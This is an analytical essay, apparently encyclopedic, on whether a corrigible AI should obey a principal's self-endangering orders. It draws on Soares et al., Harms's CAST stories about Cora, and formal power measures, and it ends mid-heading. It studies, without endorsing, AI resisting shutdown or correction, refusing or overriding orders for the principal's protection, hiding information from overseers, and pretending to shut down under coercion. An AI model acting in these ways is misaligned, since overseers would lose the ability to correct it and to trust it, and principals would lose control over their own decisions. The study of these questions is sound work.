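# Should a Corrigible AI Obey Instructions That Endanger the Person Giving Them?

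## What corrigibility is and where its two readings part

A corrigible AI accepts, and helps with, its principal's efforts to correct, change or shut it down. The principal is the person or group whose instructions and corrections the AI should follow. Researchers are interested in corrigibility because designers will probably not specify a powerful system's goals correctly at the first attempt, and a system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since it would achieve less of that goal after being corrected.

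Most writing on corrigibility deals with an AI that could harm other people or escape its makers' control. A different problem arises when a principal gives an instruction that risks their own health, money or life. One can argue from corrigibility both for and against obeying, partly because the word's meaning has broadened since researchers first defined it.

### The definition and how it has widened

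Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the term its technical meaning. On their account a corrigible AI meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
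4. It must "preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system".

Soares and colleagues included the fourth requirement because an AI that builds subsystems or rewrites its own code might leave behind a version with no off switch. Anyone who thinks a corrigible AI should refuse to help its principal die will rely on this requirement. Extending it to a programmer's death is natural enough, but Soares and colleagues did not discuss that case.

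They did show that obeying a correction and preserving the means of correction are separate things. In their model the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), *U*<sub>N</sub>, covers ordinary work. Another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, rewards shutting down. So that the agent gains nothing by paying to change the odds of a press, they add a correction to *U*<sub>S</sub> for each first action *a*:

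*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed, *a*]

Here E stands for the expected value, and the correction makes the two branches worth the same to the agent. Such an agent shuts down whenever someone presses the button, but it will give up nothing to keep the button working, so the ability to correct it wears away. It picks whichever action is better for ordinary work, however small the gain and however large the loss to safe shutdown. If it were writing control software for heavy machinery, it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines halt on command.

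Since 2015, the idea of corrigibility has expanded from shutdown to instructions in general. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as a requirement to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing that human. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposes training an AI for corrigibility and nothing else, an approach he calls Corrigibility As Singular Target (CAST). He treats obedience, conservatism, transparency and willingness to be shut down as products of one simple property. In the *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), he denied that openness to shutdown is enough for even a minimal definition, because a system with a working off switch might still manipulate the people who control the switch. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, associate corrigibility with keeping the developer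 or user informed and in control, for instance by asking for approval before an expensive purchase.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word more narrowly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, but says this does not mean "blind obedience". The model may refuse a task as a conscientious objector would, provided it does not resist through lies, sabotage or escape. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction.

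The difficulty of the problem depends on what corrigibility means. If it means only leaving oversight intact, an AI that openly refuses to follow an instruction that endangers its principal is still corrigible, and whether it should refuse depends on its other values. Corrigibility conflicts sharply with protecting the principal only if it includes doing what the principal says.

There is a further ambiguity about who does the correcting. The programmers of 2015 both gave the instructions and held the switch. In a modern product different people often do these two jobs, so it helps to have a separate word. The overseer is whoever can in fact correct or shut down the AI, and this may or may not be the person giving the instruction. (Carey and Everitt use "overseer" for the person who instructs, which works well enough for one human and one machine.)

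### Two arguments from the same property

The autonomy reading is the view that a corrigible AI, having made sure the principal understands, carries out an instruction that endangers only the principal. Set out as an argument, it runs:

- **A1.** A corrigible AI keeps its principal in control of what it does.
- **A2.** The principal exercises control mainly by giving instructions, so an AI that overrules an instruction takes some of that control away.
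- **A3.** An instruction may rest on ignorance of its consequences, but the AI can deal with this through informed confirmation: it warns the principal of the risk and checks that they understand and still want the action.
- **A4.** When the instruction endangers only the principal, nobody else's claims stand against it.
- **A5.** Therefore, after informed confirmation, a corrigible AI carries the instruction out.

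The preservation reading is the view that a corrigible AI should not help with irreversible self-harm, because it ends the principal's ability to correct the AI. An outcome is irreversible when no later decision of the principal can undo it. The argument is:

- **P1.** A corrigible AI preserves its overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down.
- **P2.** A person who has died, or who has permanently lost the capacity to direct anything, cannot correct an AI.
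- **P3.** Where the principal is the only overseer, an instruction with that result ends all correction of the AI.
- **P4.** Refusing the instruction costs the principal some control now, while carrying it out costs all control for good.
- **P5.** Therefore a corrigible AI does not help carry it out.

A2 and P4 both start from the principal's control over the AI, but A2 concerns control at the moment of the instruction, while P4 concerns control over the whole future. A defender of the preservation reading can reply to A2 that an instruction that rules out all later instructions is a peculiar exercise of control, and that obeying it leaves the AI with no further instructions from the principal to obey.

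P4 has a weakness too, because a refusal does little harm only if the principal can eventually reverse it. An AI that will keep refusing for the same reason has put itself beyond correction on that matter, which is a problem for an argument that begins with P1. P1 also sets no limit on how much preservation is enough. Soares and colleagues raised a similar difficulty when they asked how far an agent should go to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. They warned that an agent with no limit might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Applied to people, an unlimited P1 would have the AI object to everyday risks such as riding a motorcycle or eating fatty food.

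### Why preserving correction differs from kindness

The preservation reading protects the principal's ability to correct the AI, which in practice will sometimes mean keeping the principal alive. Suppose an instruction would leave the principal in lifelong pain but as able as ever to give orders. A kind assistant would balk, but the preservation reading gives the AI no reason to object. It does give the AI a strong reason to object to an instruction that would leave the principal content and well looked after but permanently unable to direct the AI, even though a kind assistant might not object.

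The reverse error is also possible, because an AI can aim at something close to human happiness and still be thoroughly incorrigible. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It would be interested to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist any attempt to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) analyses a one-round game in which an AI can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Nayebi proved that some policies in this game satisfy every corrigibility criterion that applies to a single round yet leave the human worse off on average, while others benefit the human but violate the criteria. Nayebi's own design does benefit the human, but only under further assumptions, chiefly that the human switches the AI off whenever its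 action would do more harm than good. That assumption may fail for someone who insists on an action that endangers them, at least if "benefit" means welfare and not simply what the person chooses.

### Four cases

How much the two readings differ depends on the instruction. In each of these cases, the AI can act on the principal's behalf as well as talk.

In the first case, the principal has a long-term prescription and tells the AI to cancel the refills and stop the reminders. In the second, the principal tells it to put all their savings into one speculative bet. In the third, the principal wants to cross dangerous country alone and asks the AI to plan the route and book the travel. In the fourth, carrying out the instruction would end the principal's life, as when a patient tells the AI running their ventilator to turn the ventilator off.

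| Case | Can a later decision undo it? | Can the principal still correct the AI? | Is anyone else at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a medicine | Usually, by restarting; less surely as the gap grows | Yes, unless the illness kills or incapacitates | Seldom, unless the illness is infectious or makes driving unsafe |
| Staking all savings | Only until the bet settles | Yes | People who depend on the money |
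| Solo expedition | Until the principal is beyond the reach of help | Yes, if they survive | Rescuers |
| Ending the principal's life | No | No | Nobody physically, though dependants lose support |

The second and third columns do not match, which narrows the preservation reading considerably. Losing a fortune can be as irreversible as anything short of death, but a ruined principal can still tell the AI to stop, so P2 does not apply to the bet. Syed and colleagues rank agent deployments by the likely consequences of failure. They put healthcare in the tier for irreversible harm and the management of financial accounts in the tier for significant but recoverable harm. That rule is reasonable for whole classes of product but fits a single person badly, because someone of seventy who loses everything will probably not recover it.

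The expedition carries a risk of death, and the preservation argument as it stands sets no threshold for how much risk is too much. The medicine case depends on the drug. If the drug keeps the principal's thinking clear, stopping it could gradually erode their ability to correct the AI, with no single moment at which P2 becomes true. The two conclusions directly conflict only in the fourth case.

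The last column matters mostly for the autonomy reading. Once rescuers or children stand to lose, A4 is false and the argument fails as stated. Few real decisions endanger only one person, so a defender of the autonomy reading needs to say how much risk to others is too much.

### What the AI could do

A corrigible AI has more options than obeying or refusing. In the expedition case, it can **obey** and book the flights at once. It can **warn** the principal of the danger and then book. It can **ask for confirmation**, waiting to book until the principal has shown that they understand the danger and still want to go. It can **delay**, booking next week regardless of what the principal answers today. It can **decline to help**, which leaves the principal free to book through someone else. Or it can **actively prevent** the trip, for example by cancelling tickets the principal bought without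 the AI's help.

Under the autonomy reading, the AI may warn the principal and must wait for confirmation, after which it obeys. Under the preservation reading, the AI only declines. But a principal whose instruction the AI declines may still die by another route, so if the AI has a duty to preserve correction, as the reading's first premise holds, preventing the death would seem to serve that duty better. Yet an AI that secretly cancels tickets deceives the person it answers to, and so breaks the second of the 2015 requirements to satisfy the fourth. This is a good reason to limit the preservation reading to declining.

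Askell and colleagues reach a similar ordering from a wider set of concerns. They generally prefer that an AI raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline rather than intervene unilaterally. They also want objections to come early, just as a surgeon with doubts should turn down an operation rather than stop halfway through. On the expedition, likewise, a guide that stops giving directions on the third day is more dangerous than one that declined at the start.

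An AI that exaggerates the danger to get the answer it prefers is steering the principal rather than informing them. Carey and Everitt's condition about inappropriate influence rules this out, as does the 2015 ban on manipulation. If the AI asks for informed confirmation, the principal must therefore be able to give it.

### Who the overseer is

P3 holds only where the principal is the sole overseer. The preservation argument therefore applies fully when, for example, someone runs a capable AI on their own hardware, has told nobody about it and alone holds the passwords. If that person dies and the AI keeps working, nobody can correct it, and any flaws it has will remain.

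A commercial assistant is in a different position. Askell and colleagues name three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. They write that they most directly have in mind Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct the model, but that oversight by operators and users is often important too. When a user dies, Anthropic can still retrain or withdraw the model. The preservation reading therefore gives no reason to protect that user. If the assistant should refuse an instruction that would kill the user, it must be for another reason, such as concern for the person, the law or the company's own rules.

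Many arrangements fall between the two. A spouse may know where the machine is and how to unplug it, or a small firm may have two people with the necessary access. A sole overseer can also hand the role to a successor before giving the dangerous instruction. Once the successor takes over, P3 is false and the preservation argument no longer applies, even though the principal is in as much danger as before.

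## Thought experiments about an obedient agent whose principal is at risk

The fullest treatment of an obedient AI with an endangered principal is a set of several dozen very short stories in Harms's 2024 series on CAST. They feature Cora, a purely corrigible agent, and Prince, her principal. Cora does household jobs and has powers a little like a genie's. Harms calls her "she" but asks the reader to picture an egoless, tool-like machine. In most of the stories Prince is the only person she answers to, so he is both principal and overseer, and the preservation reading applies to him in full.

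Harms wanted to show which behaviours follow from corrigibility alone. He argued that obedience does but kindness does not. He also warned that many of the situations are contrived and that Prince often uses Cora recklessly.

### What Cora does without orders

In one thought experiment, a corrigible agent named Cora notices a rusty nail sticking out of the garage wall. Her principal, Prince, might injure himself on it and fall very ill or die. He could then no longer correct her, which Cora considers among the worst possible outcomes. She would also count a guest's permanent injury as a loss, because nobody could reverse it. She checks that removing the nail won't damage the wall and that she could put it back if Prince wanted it there. Then she removes it, stores it somewhere safe and tells him.

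She reasons that a dead principal cannot correct an AI, which is premise P2 of the preservation argument. She does not mention that Prince would suffer or that his life has value. Harms himself therefore supplies the starting point of the preservation reading.

A story about a candle supplies a second premise for the preservation reading. Cora finds the candle burning in an empty room and cannot tell whether Prince left it lit on purpose. If she wrongly puts it out, he can relight it, but if she wrongly leaves it burning, he cannot get the wax back. So she blows it out and tells him. A defender of the preservation reading could argue that Cora should likewise refuse a lethal order, because Prince can repeat the order if she was wrong to refuse it but cannot withdraw it once it has killed him.

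The comparison fails because Prince has given no order about the candle. Harms uses a numerical example to show why this matters. Suppose an action is worth 100 to the principal if it goes well, but has a 40% chance of going irreversibly wrong, which is worth −100, and there is no time to ask. The expected value is +20, so an AI that simply served the principal's preferences might go ahead. A corrigible AI would hold back, Harms writes, unless the principal had already ordered the action and confirmed that he understood the risks. On this account, caution about irreversible outcomes restricts the agent only when it acts without an informed order.

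Prince's drinking tests how far Cora will go to protect him against his wishes. He likes to get drunk on Friday nights, which makes him less able to correct her that evening and more likely to fall ill or die in the long run. Cora could ignore the habit, or she could suggest that he stop and offer him a drug she has discovered that removes the desire for alcohol. She could also give him the drug without asking. She expects only this last option to work, and expects that Prince would be glad of it afterwards. She still rejects it because it might shift power from him to her and because such actions often have harmful side effects. She makes the suggestion instead, and Prince turns it down and asks her to be even warier of changing his values without his consent.

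Almost everything in the story favors intervention by a protective AI, including Prince's later approval, yet Cora still leaves the choice to him. His approval is poor evidence, since the drug would have helped to produce it. But nobody orders Cora to pour the drinks, so the story does not settle whether she should help Prince to endanger himself.

### Orders that end Prince's control

In one story, Prince orders Cora into an indefinite coma. She may never wake, and someone may destroy or alter her in the meantime. She briefly considers warning Prince that she may be unable to help him stay in control while she is in a coma, but she is highly confident that he already understands this. She shuts down without protest, reasoning that an agent with a flaw is dangerous while it runs and that any hesitation about stopping might come from the flaw.

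Cora is slower to carry out a lethal order. Prince faces a trolley problem and orders her to sacrifice him to save five people. She checks two or three times that he knows he will die and that he is thinking clearly. She also makes sure he understands that he will never again be able to correct her mistakes. She then looks for a way to save everyone and obeys when she finds none.

Another story describes what she does after Prince dies. She tries to leave a note explaining that she has no principal, in case she is mistaken about his death. If she was carrying out an order when he died, she finishes it as she normally would. Then she puts herself into a coma. She would destroy herself instead if Prince had told her to, and if he had named a successor, she would become corrigible to that person. She would respond the same way if he went missing for a long time without explanation.

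Cora's shutdown seriously weakens the preservation argument. The main reason to fear the death of a sole overseer (P3) is that a flawed AI might keep acting, but Cora stops. The remaining concerns are the harm from her past mistakes, which Prince can no longer tell her to repair, and whatever she does while finishing his last order. An AI flawed enough to need correction may also fail to shut down.

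In a passage on caution, Harms gives the general rule that a corrigible agent ordered to do something dangerous may check three times that the principal understands and accepts the danger, but ultimately complies. Harms sees the agent's job as ensuring that any irrecoverable disaster arising from its actions or inactions follows from an informed principal's decision, not as averting disaster.

He compares such an agent to an intelligent circular saw. The saw stops on command or when it is about to cut someone's fingers by accident, and it warns the user if the measurements look wrong. But it will cut flesh if the user temporarily disables the safety stop. Requiring this extra step helps distinguish a deliberate choice from an accident. Similarly, John Stuart Mill would stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge only until the man knew of the danger.

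Harms's rule also covers instructions that endanger other people, while the autonomy reading covers only those that endanger the principal alone. In another story, Prince sees a burglar in his yard and tells Cora to kill him. She warns that Prince could never undo the killing if he came to think it wrong, and she suggests disabling the man instead. Prince insists, and she kills the burglar. Harms lists this among the downsides of corrigibility, under the heading "Immorality". Harms doesn't need premise A4, because Cora gives other people's claims no weight of their own.

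Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, turned several of the stories into training material for language models. They dropped the names and replaced "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because models associate "corrigible" with ethical reasoning and with balancing several people's interests. In their version, an agent asked for coffee does as instructed "after double-checking that its action doesn't irreversibly damage things". This probably describes a routine check, because Potham and Harms also want the agent to seek advice before irreversible decisions, and there would be little point in asking if no answer could authorise one. Taken strictly, the sentence would make reversibility a condition of obeying, which could support the preservation reading.

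### Why the lethal order prevails

Cora protects Prince because he couldn't correct her if he were dead, but she lets him die when he tells her to. Harms explains that accepting Prince's choice is the straightforward way to obey, and that Cora prioritizes responding to Prince in the present over any long-term consideration.

In one story, Prince tells Cora to draw pictures of cats. Cat pictures have no obvious bearing on his power over her, so a foolish agent might conclude that it could ignore the order. Cora sees the order as an attempt to correct her mistake of not drawing cats, and she reasons that disobeying him even once would disempower him. By the same reasoning, an order that would kill the person giving it is also a correction, so an AI that refused it to preserve that person's ability to correct it would already be resisting correction.

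This is a good answer to P4, because P4 adds up the principal's control over time and Cora does not. Her priority for the present is a design choice, however, and Harms has no complete explanation for it. He leaves open why today's command should outrank yesterday's, and whether a command the agent strongly expects in the future should carry any weight now. The second question matters for the man who stakes all his savings. If expected commands counted, an AI that foresaw him begging for his money back would have a reason to hold off on the bet, even after he had confirmed it.

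Harms leans toward the view that a corrigible agent should ultimately obey commands that predictably disempower the principal, and even commands that make the agent less corrigible. He tried to measure corrigibility with equations but was unsure whether they captured this view, and he later withdrew them.

### An order that saves nobody

The trolley story is a poor test of obedience because most readers admire a man who dies for five others. Suppose instead that Prince orders Cora to let him die and gives no reason except that he wants to. Harms did not write that story, but his reasons for the trolley verdict also apply to it, since none of them involves the five. Elsewhere, Cora discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers and does not tell Prince about it because she does not care about humanitarian value.

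She also obeys a dangerous order that saves nobody. Prince wants a computer-chip factory built quickly and suggests that she copy herself to do it. She resists at first, because an error in the copies could kill or disempower him, but agrees after checking three times that he understands the risks. This plan only risks his death, whereas switching off a ventilator makes death nearly certain. Still, no other story comes closer to a principal risking his life for his own ends.

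Without the five people on the track, Cora has more to check before she obeys. She has to satisfy herself that Prince is thinking clearly. When his death would save five people, his instruction is some evidence that he is, because a clear-headed person might well make that choice. A bare wish to die offers no such evidence and may come from despair. She also has to rule out better options, and if Prince wants relief from pain, there may be several. She has more time than in the trolley case, since she can ask a man on a ventilator again next week. Under the rule she still obeys in the end, but after a much longer enquiry. Harms gives no test for clear thinking that would tell her when to stop, and if she kept extending the enquiry, she would in effect be refusing.

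The stories' value as evidence depends partly on whether people agree about them. Harms asks his readers whether they could work out Cora's response to a new situation and match the answers of others who understand corrigibility. He has proposed testing this with a quiz, with a prize for the answers that judges rate most corrigible. Agreement would suggest that corrigibility is one coherent idea, and he says that disagreement would be strong evidence against CAST. One commenter wrote that the stories explained why each behaviour was useful but did not convey that the behaviours belonged to a single concept. If the behaviours do not in fact belong together, obedience and protectiveness are separate aims, and the concept of corrigibility does not determine which should take priority when they conflict.

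People can agree about what Cora would do to the burglar and still find it appalling, so agreeing on what is corrigible does not settle what an AI should do. Nor does it show that a machine trained on such stories would act like Cora when a real person's life was at stake. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms noted that essentially no one had followed up on CAST with empirical work such as training runs or benchmarks. He defended fiction as a way to get people to spend time on a problem, but granted that it is not immune to bias.

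### The case against a protective override

Someone might accept most of this and still want one exception, for orders that would kill or incapacitate the principal. The drinking story contains the main objection. An agent that may overrule Prince for his safety has taken power from him, and it could overrule much else on the same ground. Friday drinking endangers him too. Ordering Cora into a coma also endangers him in a way, since she can no longer pull nails out of walls. An agent with a protective exception could therefore treat its own shutdown as a danger to the principal and refuse, which corrigibility is meant to prevent.

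Harms has a similar worry about AIs that aim only to give people power. Such an AI might calculate that its principal would end up most powerful if it made him superintelligent, whether or not he wanted this, before giving him the means to turn it off.

An AI with an exception for its principal's life would also tend to resist attempts to remove that exception. In an online debate about whether a nearly corrigible AI would help its makers fix it, one participant imagined an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it will not cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. That situation is so unlikely to arise that the AI looks more than 99.9% corrigible. Yet it would try to undermine any attempt to make it fully corrigible, because that would remove the protection for the frogs. Similarly, if a principal tried to delete the exception for his own life, the AI would count the attempt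 itself as a danger to him.

To distinguish acceptable from unacceptable protection, Harms introduces a second character, Ink, who resembles Cora but is not corrigible. While researching cures for diseases, Ink accidentally discovers a new chemical weapon. She keeps it secret and tries to forget the details to reduce the risk of disaster. This story and the one about the nail both appear under the heading "Protectiveness", but Cora told Prince about the nail and made sure it could go back in the wall, while Ink made the decision for her principal and hid it from him.

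The best reply is that these objections apply mainly to a broad exception. A designer could limit the exception to orders that would directly and almost certainly kill the principal, allow the AI only to decline, and exclude any order to shut down or modify the AI. Neither the drinking nor the coma would then trigger it. Harms himself allows one limited intervention. Prince makes his friend Harry a second principal, then later gets drunk and threatens Harry with a knife. Cora normally avoids taking anything from Prince's hands, but she disarms him and then checks that she has understood the situation. She justifies this by saying that Harry would think it a mistake not to protect him, so the story does not support overruling a lone principal. It does suggest that an AI can use force once without becoming a general guardian.

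A narrow exception still has to be either removable or permanent. If the principal can remove it, a determined one will do so and repeat the order, so the exception works like the saw's safety stop, as a demanding form of informed confirmation. If he cannot remove it, part of the AI is beyond correction, as with the frogs. A compromise would let him remove it only after a waiting period. This would stop impulsive orders, which is a real protection and probably the most this reply can achieve, but it would only delay settled ones.

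### Following words or following wants

Another argument for refusal is based on what the principal really wants. Seth Herd, who favours a version of corrigibility based on following instructions, suggested in a discussion with Harms that a corrigible agent wants to do what its principal wants at all times. Harms did not accept this as a description of his proposal. He gave an example in which, on Monday, he would like to feel more drawn to exercise on Tuesday, but does not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An agent that served his wants might manipulate him into the change, whereas a corrigible agent would ignore the preference and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust was unjustified.

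Herd replied that a person in this position both wants and does not want the manipulation, so the agent should ask him instead of guessing. Harms then asked how the agent would distinguish what a principal says from other evidence of what he wants, such as a diary entry. Harms imagined an AI that used nanomachines to read its principal's innermost desires. If it was confident that it knew better than the principal did, it would not stop when he told it to shut down. Herd accepted that acting on wants instead of words would be fine only if the AI had exactly the right idea of what the person wanted, which he said is hard to convey. He therefore prefers that the AI follow instructions, in a form he calls "Do What I Mean And Check".

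Harms and Herd would both have the AI question a patient who asks it to turn off his ventilator. If the patient confirmed the order but the AI still judged, perhaps from his diary, that underneath he wanted to live, an agent that served wants would have a reason to refuse that Cora lacks. But that reason has nothing to do with preserving people's ability to correct the AI, and if the AI has misread the patient, he cannot fix the mistake by telling it so. Herd's preference for instructions probably means he agrees with Harms here, despite his opening formula.

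Another reader of the series pointed out that a CAST agent does what its principal means, warns him of the consequences, and goes ahead if he insists, even when it correctly expects him to regret it.

### Coercion, and how far protection extends

Harms leaves one case undecided. An intruder who wants to make Cora his own servant holds Prince at gunpoint. Under this threat, Prince orders Cora to switch herself off at once without objecting, which would let the intruder alter her. Disobeying this direct order might get Prince shot, but obeying it would very likely hand his power to the intruder. Harms is not sure whether a corrigible Cora would shut down or only pretend to while looking for a chance to gain the upper hand. He does not expect everyone to agree, but he thinks a concept can be sound and still have hard cases at its edges.

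The case shows a gap in the rule of informed compliance. Prince fully understands the danger and can confirm the order as often as Cora asks, but he is not choosing freely, and her checks for understanding and clear thinking do not test for that. Pressure from a relative who wants an ill person to give up treatment would be harder to spot than a gun.

One reader suggested that Cora could commit in advance not to shut down in such situations and tell intruders about the commitment. Prince would presumably have to approve it beforehand. Cora would then be following his earlier instruction instead of his present one, but Harms's explanation of the lethal order depends on giving priority to the present.

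Harms also leaves open whether the agent protects the principal in general or only from the agent's own actions. Several stories suggest general protection. One involves a nail in the wall that Cora did not put there. In another, armed men come to the door looking for Prince. Cora decides against poisoning them or lying outright, misleads them without saying anything false, and then tells Prince. But Harms's rule about disasters covers only those that arise from the agent's actions or inactions.

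If the preservation reading requires an AI to protect its principal only from its own actions, the AI has done enough once it declines to book his dangerous expedition. If it must protect him in general, it also has a reason to interfere with a trip he books himself, which moves it from declining to help toward actively preventing the trip. Harms's word "inactions" makes the boundary even less clear, because an AI in charge of a ventilator can end a life by switching the machine off or by letting the battery run down.

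### Who defends refusal

The preservation reading appears to have no published advocate. It is reconstructed from premises in Harms and in Soares and colleagues, and Harms rejects its conclusion. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to defending refusal. It proposes that an AI should be corrigible to the values its designers intended rather than to the principal, and should refuse instructions that serve the principal's interests at the expense of those values, as a good employee refuses to falsify the accounts. But Prince's order to sacrifice him for five people goes against his own interests. The proposal could be stretched to include the principal's survival among the values, but the AI would then be refusing because his life matters, not because his death would end his ability to correct it.

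Potham and Harms also call for technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. They treat these limits as part of governance, alongside audits and the certification of principals. A hospital could then prevent its AI from switching off a ventilator while leaving the AI as deferential as Cora. Because someone other than the principal must set them, the limits do not help a person who is an AI's only overseer.

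Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a premise close to the preservation reading's first. Their AI tends to choose actions that raise a long-term measure of people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. They expect such an AI to follow orders, avoid irreversible changes, and protect people from harm and disempowerment. An order that would kill the principal brings the first of these behaviors into conflict with the other two. Cora resolves the conflict by putting the present first, but an AI that counts power over time would also have to weigh everything the principal could do if he lived. Whether it obeyed could then depend on how heavily the measure discounts the future.

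## Formal measures of the principal's power, now and later

An AI that weighs its principal's power over time needs a way to measure power and a rule for comparing power today with power next year. Harms proposed both in 2024, in the technical part of his CAST series, but later withdrew the equations. They are still useful because working through them shows which choices decide whether an AI obeys a lethal order.

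### Power as the difference a choice makes

Harms starts from the idea that a person has power when her values shape the world through her actions. To measure this, he compares how the world turns out when she acts on her own values with how it turns out when she acts on values picked at random. Her power is how much better the first outcome is, judged by her own values.

In symbols, let *v* be her values, *v*′ a randomly chosen set of values, and *a*(*v*) the action that someone with values *v* would take. Let *d*(*v*′, *a*) be the outcome when she performs action *a* while everything else about her, such as her facial expression, reflects *v*′. Then, with E standing for the expected value:

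power = E[*v*(*d*(*v*′, *a*(*v*)))] − E[*v*(*d*(*v*′, *a*(*v*′)))]

Both terms have random values in the first slot of *d*, so her own values can reach the world only through her action.

Harms illustrates the measure with Queen Alice's diet. On a scale from −100 to 100, Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her first servants bring what she ordered only 70% of the time, so she gets pizza 64.5% of the time and her dinners are worth 44.5 on average. If her orders were based on random values instead, every dish would be equally likely and her dinners would be worth an average of (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her power is the difference between the two averages, about 31. If the servants always bring what she ordered, her dinners are worth 70 on average and her power rises to about 57.

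A third set of servants can read Alice's body language. They always serve the dish she wants and ignore what she says. Alice eats pizza every night, but her power is zero because her order makes no difference, so the two terms are equal. Likewise, a patient has no power over an AI that acts on his hidden wishes instead of his words, even if it reads him correctly.

The measure also applies to orders given under pressure. A reader asked why the AI would not just make Alice order pizza, if pizza is easy to provide. Harms replied that her action would then no longer depend on her values, so her power would be zero. Similarly, someone forced at gunpoint to give an order would give it regardless of his values, so carrying it out gives him no power.

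To measure corrigibility, Harms averages power over all the values a person might have and asks how much the AI's behaviour raises that average compared with doing nothing. He then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the AI changes the principal's values. He knew this factor was crude, since it penalises even a conversation about the history of philosophy. It would also count against an AI that talked a despairing principal out of a lethal order, if the conversation changed what the principal valued.

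### Averaging over time or weighting the present

People's values change, so Harms gives the principal separate values, a separate action and a separate power score at each moment. He first combines the moments with a plain average, which he found had troubling consequences.

If the principal first tells the AI to turn everything into paperclips, the AI will always lean towards doing so, however often he later says he has changed his mind. Harms was unsure whether this was entirely bad, because an early order to make the world good would likewise keep influencing the AI even if the principal later developed a brain tumour.

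Shutdown is a clearer problem. An AI that switches itself off leaves the principal's future selves with less power, because they can no longer use it, so an averaging AI may resist. It may also refuse to spend resources in case a future self wants them. Evidence about what the principal will want does not help, because the measure treats his future values as random. Even if a patient proved that he would want to die on every remaining day of his life, the averaging AI would still count all the ways he could use his power on those days.

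Harms's alternative puts most of the weight on the present. A real machine must infer the time from clocks and memories, so he suggested weighting each moment by the probability that it is the present moment. An AI that is sure of the time would then serve only the principal's present values, as expressed in his present actions. Harms thought this might go too far, and that spreading the weight over nearby moments might help. He hoped this would make the AI check with its principal, but called that wishful thinking.

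One reader objected that an AI that cared only about today might rewrite itself to serve today's principal forever. Harms answered that a corrigible AI would instead point out the possible flaw and let the principal decide whether to fix it.

### A lethal order with ten periods left

Harms did not apply his equations to a lethal order. The following example is not his and is much simpler than his measure, but it isolates the effect of the weights.

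A principal has ten periods left to live, and in the first he orders the AI to do something that will certainly kill him. His power in a period is 1 if he is alive and the AI is doing what he says, and 0 otherwise. If the AI obeys, he has power 1 in the first period and 0 in the other nine. If it refuses, he has 0 in the first period and 1 in each of the others. Let *w* be the weight on the first period, with the remaining 1 − *w* shared equally among the later nine. Obeying then scores *w*, and refusing scores 1 − *w*.

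| Weight on the present (*w*) | Score for obeying | Score for refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (all periods equal) | 0.1 | 0.9 | Refuse |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Obey |
| 1 (present only) | 1 | 0 | Obey |

The AI switches from refusing to obeying when the present carries half of all the weight. The number of later periods makes no difference, because they share the remaining weight. If the weights instead shrink by a constant factor from one period to the next, the AI obeys only if each period counts for at most about half as much as the one before. With periods of a year, that is an extreme preference for the present.

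The example assumes that refusing one order doesn't reduce the principal's power over the AI later. In practice he may stop trusting the AI, or he may repeat the order and be refused again. The more a refusal reduces his later power, the weaker the case for refusing. If it halves his power in each later period, the AI should obey once the present gets a third of the total weight.

The AI's choice also depends on how often it reconsiders. Suppose it weights all remaining periods equally, and the principal repeats his order in each one. It refuses for eight periods, is indifferent in the ninth and obeys in the tenth, when there is no later control left to protect. The AI would therefore obey a principal with little time left but refuse one with a long life ahead, even if both are equally clear about what they want.

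Few dangerous orders mean certain death. If an order kills with probability *p*, obeying it still preserves the later periods with probability 1 − *p*. With ten equal periods, the AI obeys whenever *p* is below one in nine. The preservation argument lacked this kind of threshold in the case of the solo expedition. But the threshold depends on how one divides up time. If the periods are days and the principal has forty years left, the AI refuses any order with more than about a 1 in 14,600 chance of killing him. The idea of corrigibility doesn't determine whether a period should be a day or a year.

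The example leaves out anyone who could take over as overseer. It also treats power as all or nothing, a simplification that matters a great deal.

### What the equations leave out

Harms listed several gaps in the measure when he published it. It has no term for warning the principal about an outcome the principal failed to foresee, which is half of informed confirmation. It also does not specify how the AI should behave if it believes its principal is dead. Harms wanted the AI to leave a message and shut down, as Cora does in his stories, but did not know how to define death in a way that would produce this behaviour.

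The ten-period example treats a dead principal as having zero power, but Harms's equations do not quite allow this. They assume that a person always has at least a tiny chance of taking any possible action, which is untrue of the dead. They also compare the principal's values with the values he would have had if the AI had done nothing, and there is no obvious way to compare a dead man's values with a living man's.

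Harms also had no proof that his measure makes the AI obey orders that disempower the principal, as he thinks it should. The ten-period example suggests that whether the AI obeys depends on the weights, and that it would not obey under a plain average.

### How the measure rewards ruin

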